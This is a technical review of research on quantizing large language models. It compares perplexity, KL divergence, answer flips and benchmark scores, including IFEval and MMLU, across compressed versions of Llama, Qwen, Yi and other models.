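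Chen and colleagues point to another weakness of plain GPTQ, which in the form they describe fixes the scales before it corrects the weights. A correction can then push a weight outside the range of allowed values. GPTQ clips that weight to the nearest end of the range, which can cause a large error. Their upper bound on GPTQ's error holds only when no clipping occurs. At 3 bits the steps between allowed values are about twice as wide as at 4, so the corrections are larger and clipping is more likely. However, clipping should also raise WikiText perplexity, so it can be at most part of the reason the model gives broken answers while its perplexity stays low.

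### When WikiText-2 and C4 disagree

The choice of test text can affect how much perplexity rises after quantization. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPTQ, calibrated on C4, to quantize Qwen3-8B to 2 bits. Perplexity rose from 9.71 to 52.1 on WikiText-2 and from 13.3 to 43.5 on C4. It was therefore lower on Wikipedia than on web pages before quantization, but higher afterward. Chen and colleagues found the same reversal in a separate run at about 2.1 bits, where perplexity rose from 9.73 to 57.51 on WikiText-2 and from 13.55 to 36.14 on C4.

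Calibrating on C4 would help to explain why C4 suffered less. Results with WikiText-2 as the calibration text fit this explanation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FidelityQ*, quantized Llama 2 7B to 2 bits with a GPTQ variant and evenly spaced values, using 512 WikiText-2 passages. This time C4 suffered more:

| Model and method | Calibration text | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity | Rise in C4 perplexity |
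|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GPTQ, 2-bit | C4 | 5.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Llama 2 7B, GPTQ variant, 2-bit | WikiText-2 | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| Qwen3-32B, round-to-nearest, 4-bit | none | 5.1 times | 3.2 times |

In the last row, also from the Qwen3 study, round-to-nearest used no calibration text, yet WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 7.61 to 38.5 and C4 perplexity only from 10.8 to 35.0. Something other than calibration must therefore make perplexity rise more on Wikipedia text in these models. Perhaps rounding removes some of the advantage they gained from training on Wikipedia. The calibration text may still matter for GPTQ, but the Qwen3-8B reversal is weaker evidence of that than it first appears.

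The same round-to-nearest model shows the opposite pattern to the Llama case. Zheng and colleagues quantized it with a single scale for each channel, without smaller groups. Its WikiText-2 perplexity was five times the baseline's, but its MMLU score fell only from 81.2% to 78.4%. Judged by perplexity alone, it would look far more damaged than the 3-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B.

#### Which text ranks methods better

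For someone choosing between methods, the ranking matters more than the size of the increase. The *FidelityQ* paper compares several 2-bit versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, including these four:

| 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B-Base | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | Average of seven tests (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResComp | 11.21 | 22.82 | 51.56 | 36.06 |
| GPTQ variant, even spacing | 11.55 | 25.78 | 49.43 | 30.69 |
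| DB-LLM | 11.62 | 23.33 | 49.84 | 27.55 |
| QuaRot | 12.58 | 23.02 | 53.29 | 43.93 |

ResComp is another method based on GPTQ's corrections, and DB-LLM builds each 2-bit weight from two binary parts. QuaRot has the worst WikiText-2 perplexity of the four but the best average accuracy, and it leads on MMLU by almost 8 points. Its C4 perplexity is second best, less than 1% above ResComp's. The evenly spaced version beats QuaRot on WikiText-2 but does worse on everything else. C4 perplexity tracks accuracy better than WikiText-2 perplexity here, though not perfectly, since DB-LLM beats the evenly spaced version on C4 but not on MMLU.

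Chen and colleagues also tested their own method with two sets of calibration text. For Llama 2 7B at 2 bits, switching from 512 WikiText-2 passages to 4,096 passages from a mixture of sources lowered WikiText-2 perplexity from 7.11 to 6.62 and C4 perplexity from 9.74 to 9.53. MMLU accuracy rose from 29.5% to 37.3%. The more varied text may have helped the model keep its knowledge, but the mixed sample was also eight times as large, so the comparison does not separate the effects of variety and size. WikiText-2 perplexity improved by 7% and C4 perplexity by 2%, whereas WikiText-2 should have improved less than C4 if the WikiText-2 sample had mainly helped the model fit Wikipedia.

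Disagreements are smaller when compression does little damage. *JARQ* (2026) tests an extra refinement step on four quantized versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The step lowered C4 perplexity for all four, by at most 0.54%, but WikiText-2 perplexity for only three, by at most 3.02%. Anyone testing the fourth version only on WikiText-2 would have concluded that the step did not help.

Fewer papers report Penn Treebank perplexity separately. *GANQ* (2025) does so for OPT models at 4 and 3 bits. Its method, which spaces the allowed values unevenly, had lower perplexity than round-to-nearest, GPTQ and OmniQuant in every setting, on both C4 and Penn Treebank. The best method was therefore the same on both texts, despite Penn Treebank's odd format. Averaging perplexity over all three texts, as Jin and colleagues did for the first-generation Qwen models, can hide differences in how methods rank on each text.

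### Whether the GPTQ run was faulty

A fault in the GPTQ code generally seems unlikely, because the same setup worked on other models. At 3 bits, Kim and colleagues measured these scores:

| Model | Baseline accuracy (%) | 3-bit GPTQ accuracy (%) | Baseline MT-Bench | 3-bit GPTQ MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.76 | 40.43 | 7.54 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.40 | 66.58 | 7.56 | 6.88 |
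| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.95 | 67.24 | 7.21 | 6.98 |

Independent results for 3-bit GPTQ on other models also look more like the last two rows. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the first-generation Qwen models lost about five points of average accuracy. Perplexity rose by roughly 15% both for the 72B Qwen model in those tests and for Llama 3.1 8B here, but Llama lost 27 points. These comparisons involve different models, benchmarks and calibration texts, so they show that such a collapse is unusual but don't rule it out.

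The pattern would fit well if perplexity was measured on a good copy of the model and the benchmarks were run on a faulty one. For example, if perplexity was measured before the model was saved to disk and the benchmarks were run afterward, an error in saving could ruin every benchmark score without affecting perplexity. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened. The weak 4-bit scores are some evidence against it, since they suggest that GPTQ worked poorly on this model even without such a fault, but a milder form of the same fault could also have caused them.

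Repeating the 3-bit run on Llama 3.1 8B would help distinguish between the explanations. If a fresh sample of WikiText-2 passages produced a working model, the original result would have come from a fault or an unlucky sample. If the model broke again with WikiText-2 but worked when calibrated on C4 or chats, the calibration text would be the likely cause. If it broke with every calibration text, the problem would probably lie in how GPTQ handles this model's outliers.

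## Unchanged accuracy and changed answers in Llama 2 and Yi

The 3-bit Llama was so badly broken that any multiple-choice test would have shown it. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues compared models' answers to each question before and after compression, looking for damage that accuracy scores miss. On MMLU, accuracy usually fell by less than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes flips and argued that both accuracy and perplexity hide them. Their results support this for accuracy, but their case against perplexity is weaker, because ranking the compressed versions by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by flips.

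### Models, schemes and tests

The main tests used five chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, with 6 and 34 billion. Dutta and colleagues quantized them with six schemes. Two of these, LLM.int8() and a 4-bit format, came from the bitsandbytes library. The others were GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits and SmoothQuant at 8 bits.

The seven tests that used fixed-text scoring were MMLU, HellaSwag, the easy and hard parts of ARC, PIQA (physical common sense), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). GSM8K, TriviaQA and MT-Bench required written answers. Dutta and colleagues later added Llama 3 and Qwen2 models.

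Outside MT-Bench, the models always chose the most probable token or option, so the same model would give the same answers every time. Random sampling can cause flips even without compression. When Dutta and colleagues ran the uncompressed Llama 3 8B Instruct twice on a function-calling test with random sampling, 23.5% of the outcomes differed.

The first row below gives each model's baseline accuracy on MMLU. The other cells give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the percentage of questions that flipped:

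| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Yi 6B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (%) | 47.21 | 53.54 | 63.17 | 62.95 | 74.89 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 / 4.15 | −0.10 / 3.35 | −0.55 / 3.32 | 0.00 / 3.62 | +0.05 / 2.51 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 / 0.60 | +0.07 / 0.43 | −0.01 / 0.26 | +0.15 / 1.40 | +0.03 / 1.05 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 / 13.62 | −1.34 / 8.65 | −0.24 / 3.73 | – | – |
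| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 / 8.26 | −0.14 / 6.49 | −0.45 / 4.26 | −1.53 / 9.36 | −1.71 / 7.05 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 / 7.50 | −0.15 / 6.36 | −0.76 / 4.05 | −1.00 / 7.66 | −0.68 / 4.47 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 / 10.65 | −1.31 / 8.09 | −0.78 / 5.65 | −2.07 / 10.90 | −1.57 / 7.44 |

Llama 2 13B with 4-bit GPTQ is a better example of hidden change than the version behind the 13.6% figure, which also lost the most accuracy. Its score fell only 0.14 points from the baseline, or about 20 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, but about 465 answers changed from right to wrong and about 445 from wrong to right.

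Dutta and colleagues left SmoothQuant out of this table for both Yi models, but elsewhere in the paper they report that it changed 36.4% of Yi 34B's right answers and 55.2% of its wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, accuracy would have fallen by 13 points. The base version of Llama 2 7B also lost 8 points with SmoothQuant. The paper's claim that all six schemes had a negligible effect on accuracy therefore holds only for the runs in the table.

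### Why flips nearly cancel

It seems odd that gains and losses are so close. Llama 2 70B gets 63% of MMLU questions right, so more of its answers could become wrong than could become right. A wrong answer that changed at random would also have only a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance using the top margin, which is the probability of the model's first choice minus that of its second. Rounding changes the probabilities a little, which can reverse a narrow lead but rarely a wide one. For Llama 2 70B, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers changed more easily. The answer stayed the same under all six schemes on 84% of questions, and the margin on those questions averaged 0.73. The margin averaged 0.06 on questions whose answer changed under four of the schemes.

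With the 4-bit bitsandbytes format, 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed. For every 100 questions, that means:

right answers lost = 63.2 × 0.050 = 3.2

wrong answers changed = 36.8 × 0.132 = 4.9

share that must become right to keep accuracy the same = 3.2 / 4.9 = 65%

The flip rate and the accuracy together imply that only about 50% of the wrong answers that changed became right, a gain of 2.4 answers per 100 questions. Accuracy therefore fell by 0.8 points. If one in three had become right, it would have fallen by about 1.5 points.

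The share is above one in three because most flips happen when two options are nearly tied. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 36%, B 34% and the other two 15% each, and that these probabilities are accurate, so A is right in 36% of such cases. If rounding moves B ahead of A, the model loses a right answer 36% of the time, gains one 34% of the time and replaces one wrong answer with another 30% of the time. A hundred such swaps would reduce the number of right answers by only two on average. In the actual 4-bit model, about 40% of changed answers went from right to wrong, 30% from wrong to right and 30% from one wrong answer to another.

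The same calculation for all five models, again with the 4-bit bitsandbytes format, gives these approximate shares:

| Model | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) | Share that must become right (%) | Share that did (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 19.9 | 58 | 43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.7 | 16.9 | 59 | 43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0 | 13.2 | 65 | 50 |
| Yi 6B | 10.3 | 23.9 | 73 | 50 |
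| Yi 34B | 6.0 | 19.4 | 92 | 60 |

In every model, the answers that changed from wrong to right only partly offset those that changed from right to wrong. Offsetting these losses also gets harder as models improve, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers that could become right.

The flip rate also helps show whether a small loss of accuracy is real. If the answers to a fraction F of n questions flip, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(F/n). For the 4-bit Llama 2 70B this is 0.2 points, so its loss of 0.8 points is about four standard errors. Llama 2 13B lost 0.14 points with GPTQ, which is less than one standard error.

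A compressed model's answers can flip even if it has learned nothing new. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B, 6.05% of its answers on the hard part of ARC flipped, while its accuracy rose from 53.24% to 53.49%.

#### Written solutions

Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes cancel out less reliably when a model writes out a solution. On GSM8K's math problems, the 4-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama 2 70B flipped on 18.3% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.2%. But Llama 3 8B flipped on 27.5% of questions in the same format, and its accuracy fell by 12.9 points. That works out to about 20% of all questions going from right to wrong and 7% going from wrong to right.

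Near-ties between options can't explain flips on GSM8K, since a wrong calculation can end in any number. Compression also made the model more likely to repeat the question's text until it reached the length limit, without ever giving an answer. The uncompressed Llama 3 8B did this on 2.0% of GSM8K questions, and the 4-bit version did it on 3.7%.

### MT-Bench scores and individual answers

To find out whether models with many flips also write worse answers, Dutta and colleagues ran MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge:

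| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Yi 6B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.375 | 6.515 | 7.431 | 6.187 | 7.387 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 6.375 | 6.540 | 7.059 | 5.937 | 7.220 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 6.384 | 6.515 | 7.225 | 6.087 | 7.337 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 6.377 | 6.862 | 7.003 | – | – |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6.018 | 6.459 | 6.801 | 5.751 | 7.156 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 6.015 | 6.443 | 6.937 | 6.096 | 7.053 |
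| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 6.317 | 6.806 | 7.018 | 5.840 | 7.185 |

Every compressed version of Llama 2 70B scored below the baseline, and the 4-bit GPTQ version scored lowest, at 6.801 against the baseline's 7.431. Most of that drop was in the second turn of the conversations, where the average grade fell from 7.35 to 6.39. The first-turn average fell only from 7.50 to 7.21. A larger drop in the second turn is expected if errors in the first answer carry over into the second.

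However, some versions of Llama 2 13B scored up to 0.35 higher than their baseline, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to inaccurate grading by GPT-4. Llama 2 70B with 8-bit GPTQ flipped on only 0.26% of MMLU questions but scored 0.21 lower on MT-Bench. Very small changes might matter more in long answers, but a difference of this size could also be chance. The six drops for Llama 2 70B aren't independent evidence, because all six are measured from the same baseline score. If that score was too high by chance, every compressed version would look worse than it is.

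Among the larger models, Dutta and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores were more closely related to MMLU flips (a rank correlation of −0.75) than to MMLU accuracy (0.36). The relationship isn't close enough for flips to be used to choose between versions of one model. For example, the 4-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama 2 70B had the most flips but a better MT-Bench score than the 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ versions.

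They also read the models' answers, comparing Llama 2 70B at 16 bits with its 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes versions. They summarize ten of roughly 30 questions with similar problems. When asked to rewrite an answer so that every sentence began with the letter A, the 4-bit model also capitalized the second word of each sentence. When asked to list only books published after 1980, it included some from 1954. It also did not begin a story with the sentence it was given. They judged the 4-bit model significantly worse than the 16-bit model, with the 8-bit model in between.

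Some of these judgments are debatable. One question asks what happens to the radius and period of a satellite's circular orbit if its speed decreases. Only the 16-bit model gave the expected answer, that both increase, and Dutta and colleagues also judged its explanation correct. But its physics is wrong, like that of the compressed models. The full answer first claims that the satellite's potential energy stays constant and then that the satellite rises, which would increase its potential energy.

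Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this reading was subjective and may not be representative. Choosing examples in which the compressed models had problems also makes those models look worse than a random sample would. A fairer test would have people compare all 80 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer.

### What perplexity can hide

Perplexity can hide changes much as accuracy does, because it averages over tokens. For example, if the tokens in a four-token text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, compression could halve the first and double the last, and perplexity would stay at 3.16.

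KL divergence doesn't allow this kind of cancellation. With p for the baseline's probabilities, q for the compressed model's, tᵢ for the real token at position i and v for any token in the vocabulary, the two measures over N positions are:

change in log-perplexity = (1/N) × Σᵢ ln(pᵢ(tᵢ) / qᵢ(tᵢ))

KL divergence = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) × ln(pᵢ(v) / qᵢ(v))

Both average the logarithm of the same ratio. The first averages it over the tokens in the real text, and the second over all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the baseline gives each one. The first is negative when the compressed model predicts the text better than the baseline does, but the second can't be negative, because no other probabilities can predict tokens sampled from the baseline better on average than the baseline's own.

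For example, suppose only two tokens are possible, and compression changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.12. If the first token actually follows 90% of the time, log-perplexity also rises by 0.12. If it follows only 70% of the time, the baseline was overconfident, and log-perplexity falls by 0.15. So log-perplexity rises by about as much as the KL divergence when the baseline's predictions match the text well, but it doesn't reflect the full change when compression happens to offset the baseline's mistakes.

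#### The argument from symmetric noise

Dutta and colleagues plotted how much each token's log-probability changed after quantization and found the changes roughly symmetric around zero. They argue that symmetric noise leaves the average log-probability, and therefore perplexity, the same.

One test added random noise to the output log-probabilities of the chat version of Llama 2 13B. As the noise increased, perplexity stayed at 5.70, while KL divergence rose to 0.20, then 1.86, then 5.67. The share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

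Quantization disturbs a model before its last step, which converts raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding noise directly to the probabilities skips this step, so the noisy values no longer add up to 1 and aren't probabilities. The conversion also makes the effect of symmetric noise uneven. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 and noise moves its logit up or down by 1 with equal chance. Its probability becomes 0.73 or 0.27, and its average negative log-probability rises from 0.69 to 0.81, because the downward move increases it more than the upward move reduces it.

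For small independent noise with variance σ² on every logit, the expected rise at one position is:

expected rise in log-perplexity ≈ (σ²/2) × (1 − Σᵥ p(v)²)

The rise is second order, so doubling the noise quadruples it. The expected KL divergence equals this rise, whichever token comes next in the text. Perplexity would have risen from 5.70 to about 7, 37 and 1,650 if Dutta and colleagues had normalized the noisy values before computing it. Their KL figures must come from normalized values, because otherwise they would also have averaged about zero.

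They say it isn't clear that this noise represents compression accurately. Their measurements on the base version of Llama 2 13B suggest that it doesn't. In the table below, perplexity and KL divergence come from WikiText-2, and the last two columns from MMLU:

| Version of Llama 2 13B | Perplexity | Rise in log-perplexity | KL divergence | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) | MMLU flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
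| Baseline | 4.57 | – | – | – | – |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 4.57 | 0.000 | 0.00008 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 4.61 | 0.009 | 0.006 | −0.16 | 5.10 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 4.68 | 0.024 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 9.22 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 4.72 | 0.032 | 0.03 | −1.97 | 11.74 |

Log-perplexity rose by about as much as the KL divergence, as the calculation with normalized noise predicts. An average shift of 0.03 would be hard to see in a plot of individual tokens, which may be why the changes looked symmetric.

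#### Why a small rise can mean many flips

Perplexity made the change in this model look small. It rose by less than 1%, from 4.57 to 4.61, but 5% of the MMLU answers flipped.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, explains the difference in scale. A small disturbance changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size, so flips should grow with the square root of KL divergence. In Llama 2 13B, KL divergence rises about 73-fold from 8-bit GPTQ to 8-bit bitsandbytes, which predicts an 8.6-fold rise in flips, and flips rise 8.5-fold. This is only one model, and KL divergence and flips were measured on different texts, so the close fit may be partly luck.

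Felicio measured the relationship between KL divergence and flips on 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models, counting a flip whenever the most probable next token changed. Flips closely followed the square root of KL divergence for any one model and text, but the ratio between them varied fourfold across models and texts. As a result, in 11% of the comparisons Felicio made between different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more flips. This happened in only 1% of comparisons using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Total variation was also easier to interpret, because the share of changed tokens was typically about 1.05 times its value.

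Very small KL values also require careful calculation. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard calculation in low-precision arithmetic was least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original.

### Whether flips mean harm

A flip can be an improvement, so a high flip rate alone doesn't show that a model got worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction:

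compressed score = baseline score + V × (2f − 1)

V is the percentage of questions that flip, and f is the share of those flips that are gains. For the 4-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama 2 70B, V is 5.65 and f is 0.43, which gives the loss of 0.78 points. If f were 0.5, the score would stay the same however many questions flipped.

Across 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral AI, those with a higher KL divergence from the baseline had lower average scores on tests that included coding, mathematics and following instructions. The rank correlations were −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the baseline, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. In these versions, KL divergence still correlated with how many answers flipped (0.94 and 0.55), but it did not reliably predict whether the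 flips were gains or losses.

Range restriction accounts for at least part of this. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "close to the baseline" so that the correlation inside it would not be significant. They got similar results when they kept every version with at least 99% of the baseline's score, but that leaves very little variation in scores to predict. Only 16 to 22 versions of each model met either definition, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. Nikolić and colleagues also work at ByteShape, which made some of the quantized models they tested.

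Felicio reports that two ways of pruning Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K text and nearly the same share of changed tokens. But one lowered GSM8K accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8, so knowing how many tokens changed would not have helped anyone choose between them.

However, *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models kept their baseline accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01, and above that lost accuracy roughly in proportion to it. This is compatible with what Nikolić and colleagues found, because a low KL divergence can be good evidence that a model is undamaged even if it can't show which of two nearly undamaged models is better.

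Dutta and colleagues anticipated much of the objection. They describe flips only as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed, which may or may not cause visible harm, and accept that accuracy may be enough when the task closely resembles the benchmark. Their main reply is that people quantize a model to get a copy that is cheaper to run, so any difference from the original counts against the copy. This reply is most convincing when someone has already tested the original and wants to rely on those results, since a copy that fails on different questions needs testing again. It is less convincing for someone who only wants the best model that fits on a graphics card.

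### Agreement question by question

In July 2026, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, proposed measuring the share of questions that both the baseline and the compressed model answer correctly, which they call correctness agreement. If the two models' accuracies are a and b and their agreement is c, then:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

flips = a + b − 2c

Two models that each score 60% could therefore both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. If both were right on only 20%, the other 80% of answers would have flipped between right and wrong with no change in accuracy.

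They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is 1 when two models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, and about 0 when they agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. The correction is useful on tests with few answer options, where even poor models often agree by luck.

Rababah and colleagues tested four models in llama.cpp's formats, from 8 bits down to 2. Their highest agreement was 68.2%, for Mistral 7B on ARC in the 6-bit Q6_K format, which they interpret as a flip rate of 31.8%. That figure mistakenly counts questions both models got wrong as flips. Both models were right on 68.2% of questions, while the baseline scored 80.8% and the compressed model 71.0%. So 12.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, which makes the flip rate 15.4%.

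Even the corrected rates probably overstate the effect of quantization, as the ARC results for two of the models suggest:

| Version | Mistral 7B accuracy (%) | Mistral 7B flips (%) | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.8 | – | 81.1 | – |
| Q8_0 | 71.0 | 16.2 | 64.2 | 21.3 |
| Q4_K | 71.2 | 16.0 | 64.5 | 21.8 |
| Q2_K | 68.2 | 18.4 | 62.8 | 25.3 |

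Llama 3.1 8B lost 17 points when compressed from 16 to 8 bits, but none from 8 to 4. Its WikiText-2 perplexity followed a similar pattern, rising from 6.45 at 16 bits to 8.12 at 8 bits and 8.35 at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits normally does almost no damage, as in the Qwen models that Jin and colleagues tested. Vicuna 7B gained 10 points on ARC at 8 bits. The most likely explanation is that the baselines and the compressed models ran with different software or prompts, and that this caused most of the flips.

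Another problem with the Winogrande results is that Vicuna was close to guessing. It scored 52% both before and after 6-bit quantization, and each question has only two options. Rababah and colleagues cite this as a case where equal accuracy hides changed answers, since about 45% of the answers flipped, but two unrelated models with 52% accuracy would differ on about 50% of questions. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B scored 66% on Winogrande, and 8-bit GPTQ flipped only 0.55% of its answers.

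Comparing the compressed versions with each other is more informative, since they presumably ran under the same conditions. For both models in the table, the flip rate barely changed from 8 bits to 4 but rose by two to four points at 2 bits. Running the 16-bit models through llama.cpp as well would show how many of the remaining flips came from quantization.

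## Instruction following and knowledge tests in Llama 3.1 and 3.2

Compression can sharply lower a model's instruction-following score with little or no loss in its knowledge score, or do the reverse. In 2025, Lee and colleagues reported both patterns in Llama 3.1 405B. With 4-bit AWQ, its IFEval score fell by 28.66 points while its MMLU score rose by 1.73. With 8-bit SmoothQuant, IFEval fell by only 5.84 points, but MMLU fell by 10.70 and the harder MMLU-Pro by 41.77. Lee and colleagues concluded that quantized models often struggle to follow instructions. But most of their data show only a small loss at 4 bits, and some of the largest drops may come from software, settings or an error in the table.

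### Tests and scoring

Lee and colleagues tested twelve chat models, including Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion. They used AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits, SmoothQuant at 8 bits, and FP8, though not every method on every model. They generated text by always taking the most probable token.

Twelve of the thirteen tests came from two public leaderboards run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The first leaderboard includes MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K, Winogrande and the hard part of ARC. The second has IFEval, GPQA, MATH (competition mathematics), MuSR (long reasoning puzzles), BIG-Bench Hard or BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks), and MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options instead of four.

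The second leaderboard rescales its multiple-choice scores so that guessing gives 0:

rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

A score of 60 on MMLU-Pro therefore means that the model got 64% of the questions right. The IFEval score has no such correction and is the average of the strict prompt-level and instruction-level accuracies.

### Opposite failures in the 405B model

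| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 76.18 | 83.98 | 60.01 | 88.40 | 94.84 |
| FP8 | 72.44 | 85.91 | 59.67 | 88.32 | 95.38 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 72.90 | 85.79 | 59.11 | 88.17 | 94.24 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 47.52 | 85.71 | 58.63 | 88.04 | 94.84 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 70.34 | 73.28 | 18.24 | 87.53 | 92.72 |

The AWQ version of the 3B model scored lower on IFEval than the uncompressed model, which got 53.56, but it could still write good answers. Its GSM8K score stayed the same, its MATH score rose by about a point, and its MT-Bench grade barely changed. Its HellaSwag score fell by only 0.36 points.

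SmoothQuant lowered scores most on tests where the model has to pick a letter. Besides its losses on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the model lost 9.52 points on GPQA and 12.35 on BBH, where many tasks have lettered options. On HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande, the evaluation program scores the text of each option instead, and the changes were −0.87, −1.71 and +0.95. The model may have kept much of its knowledge but become worse at matching an answer to its letter. This could also explain Mixtral's MMLU losses when its attention layers had fewer bits. However, the ARC questions are at school level, so they wouldn't show a loss of more advanced knowledge.

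Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation. SmoothQuant's designers developed it for the activation outliers they saw in models of up to 175 billion weights, and it may not handle the outliers in a larger model. Lee and colleagues list the calibration text for every compressed version of the five models except this one.

### The origin of the baseline

Lee and colleagues write that they did not measure the original 405B model, because the tests would have taken over 30 days. Yet they include a 16-bit row for it in both leaderboard tables without giving a source.

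The row probably didn't come from the leaderboards. The first leaderboard closed in June 2024, and Meta released the model that July, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A copy of the second leaderboard's table from Hugging Face lists no model with more than 141 billion weights. The row's scores also differ from Meta's own, which are 87.3% on MMLU and 88.6% on IFEval.

Lee and colleagues may have run the baseline later and left the old sentence in place. An earlier version of the paper has the same sentence but different averages for the 405B model, so they evidently reran or rescored some tests. The baseline's IFEval score of 76.18 is also close to the 75.48 they measured for the uncompressed 70B model, which would fit a run with the same settings.

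The MMLU baseline looks too low. The FP8, GPTQ and AWQ versions all score 1.7 to 1.9 points above it. Chance can't explain these gains, because the standard error of such a change would be 0.2 points if 5% of the answers flipped. Three different rounding methods are also unlikely to improve a model by the same amount. The FP8 version is a safer reference, because FP8 did little damage to the other models. Compared with FP8, AWQ lost 0.2 points on MMLU and 25 on IFEval, while SmoothQuant lost 13 on MMLU and only 2 on IFEval.

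### A possible slip in the AWQ score

The IFEval score of 47.52 could be a typing error. Swapping its first two digits gives 74.52, which would be the best IFEval score of the four compressed versions and fit AWQ's other results. Lee and colleagues calculated both the drop of 28.66 points and the version's average from 47.52, so any such error would have come before those calculations.

The paper's tables contain other mistakes. In an earlier version, the 1B model with AWQ had the same score, 53.82, on HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The published version corrects MMLU to 40.51 but gives the drop as 4.39 points instead of 4.93. The paper also doesn't discuss the AWQ version's IFEval score, although it shows by far the largest drop on that test. The IFEval score may still be right, but it is too uncertain to rely on much without a second run.

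### How large an IFEval drop has to be

With IFEval's 541 prompts, a score of 76% has a standard error of 1.8 points and a score of 50% one of 2.1. The average also includes instruction-level accuracy, which should make little difference. This table gives the change in IFEval score for every compressed version of the five models. Where there are two figures for 4-bit GPTQ, the first comes from a tool called AutoGPTQ and the second from LLM Compressor:

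| Model | Baseline | FP8 | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | Standard error of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.61 | +1.57 | +0.07 | −10.40 | −16.01 | – | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.56 | −0.24 | +0.40 | −2.06 | −0.75 | – | 2.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.09 | −0.93 | +0.16 | −2.12 | −2.14 / −5.28 | +0.44 | 2.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.48 | +0.27 | −0.70 | −0.33 | −2.22 / −2.77 | −8.82 | 1.85 |
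| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.18 | −3.74 | −5.84 | −28.66 | −3.28 | – | 1.83 |

Ten of the 24 versions lost more than one standard error: all four versions of the 405B model, three of the 70B, two of the 1B and one of the 8B.

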